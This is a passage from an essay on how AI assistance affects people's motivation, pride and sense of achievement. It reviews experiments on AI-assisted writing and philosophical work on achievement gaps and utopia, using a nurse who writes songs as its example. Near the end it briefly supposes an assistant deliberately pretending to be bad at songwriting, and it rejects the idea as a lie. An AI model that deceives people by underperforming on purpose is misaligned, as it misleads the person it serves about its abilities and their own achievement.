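*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments, with 3,562 participants, on how people feel when an AI system does part of their work. According to Fortune (2025), the tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both alone. Using AI improved the work, but participants who then worked without it reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation (their interest and enjoyment) and a 20% rise in boredom.

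These figures describe what happened when the help stopped. They don't show that people enjoyed the assisted task less, and the second task may have seemed dull only by comparison. Dataconomy (2025) reports that participants also felt more in control once they were working alone, so people can feel in control of a task without enjoying it. However, few people write performance reviews for their own sake, and someone who loved writing songs might react differently.

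Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, studied something closer to songwriting. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. On the second day, they assigned students at random to one of three ways of working:

- **Confirmation:** ChatGPT did everything from the first idea to the final edit, and the student approved or rejected the results.
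- **Human ideas:** the student thought of the story and outlined it alone, then ChatGPT drafted and edited it.
- **Copilot:** the student and ChatGPT worked together throughout.

All three took about the same time. Students in the confirmation group were the least satisfied. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how far the process let them achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 without AI to 4.31 with it. The other groups had no comparable fall, but the difference between the groups' changes could have been chance. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story", and another was "far from proud" of the result. In essays written afterwards, the confirmation group expressed less pride than the other two groups combined. An AI model classified the essays, and a person checked a fifth of them. The result narrowly missed the stricter significance threshold that Hosanagar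 and Ahn used because they were comparing ten themes.

Raters' scores for the quality of the stories changed by 0.43 points less favourably from the first day to the second in the confirmation group than in the copilot group. The confirmation group's stories were also the most alike, presumably because their ideas came from the same model. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, and a current one might well remove the difference in quality. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to last because they think it reflects a basic desire to exercise judgement and feel ownership, but their experiment can't test that prediction.

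The results fit the idea that much of the value of creating lies in working out what to make. Students who supplied the plot and let ChatGPT write the sentences seemed about as proud as those who worked on everything. In a song, though, much of the working out is in choosing the words. If the nurse supplied only the theme of night shifts and the assistant wrote every line, she would have done much less of the creating than a student who planned a whole story.

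A hedonist can accept all this, since satisfaction and pride are pleasant. But she would want assistants to leave coming up with ideas to people only as long as they enjoy it. The students were also working for course credit and may not have wanted to write a story.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI. *Generative AI an academic equalizer* cites reviews and experiments in which students' motivation rose when they used AI in their learning. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work more meaningful when they took part in decisions alongside an AI system and remained accountable for the outcome. These findings needn't conflict with the others, because a tool that helps people attempt something harder may affect them differently from one that does all the work for them. In *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*,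 Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025) have registered a trial that will compare people's motivation when they design a book cover with ChatGPT and with another person. The trial may run until 2029.

### When the assistant's song is better

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021), in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, argue that achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation threatens it. Philosophers already worried about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and no person deserves the blame. An achievement gap is the reverse, in which a machine helps produce something good and no person deserves much of the credit. There would be an achievement gap if the nurse's friends loved the assistant's song and congratulated her for it.

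She can avoid the gap by writing her own song, because nobody is waiting for it. A professional jingle writer may not be able to do that if her employer wants forty jingles by Friday. An assistant that respected her wish to create would then work against the employer who paid for the assistant, and asking her what the song is for would not help much. Her problem has more to do with who decides how she works than with the assistant's theory of wellbeing.

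In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines that technology has solved every practical problem and that machines do everything better than people can. Most of our reasons for doing things would disappear, because machines could produce the results without us. People could still invent purposes, as Suits's utopians do when they play games. Bostrom thinks some other purposes could survive too, because they call for a particular person to act. For example, a tradition may require its followers to take part themselves, so they couldn't honour it by sending a robot in their place.

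The nurse's song could have a purpose of this kind. If her friends want to hear something she has written, a better song by a machine is no substitute. But Ruth's songs stayed in a drawer, and nobody was hoping to hear them. If only the quality of the songs mattered, a machine that wrote better ones would leave her with no reason to write. If only her pleasure mattered, she would have a reason to write until she found something more pleasant to do. If writing songs was good for her in itself, the machine doesn't affect that reason.

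An assistant can't make people need her songs again. It could pretend to be bad at writing them, but then her pride would depend on a lie, like the pride of Nozick's artist whose friends only pretend to admire him. If she asks, it could instead tell her that the second verse is weaker than the first and let her work out why.
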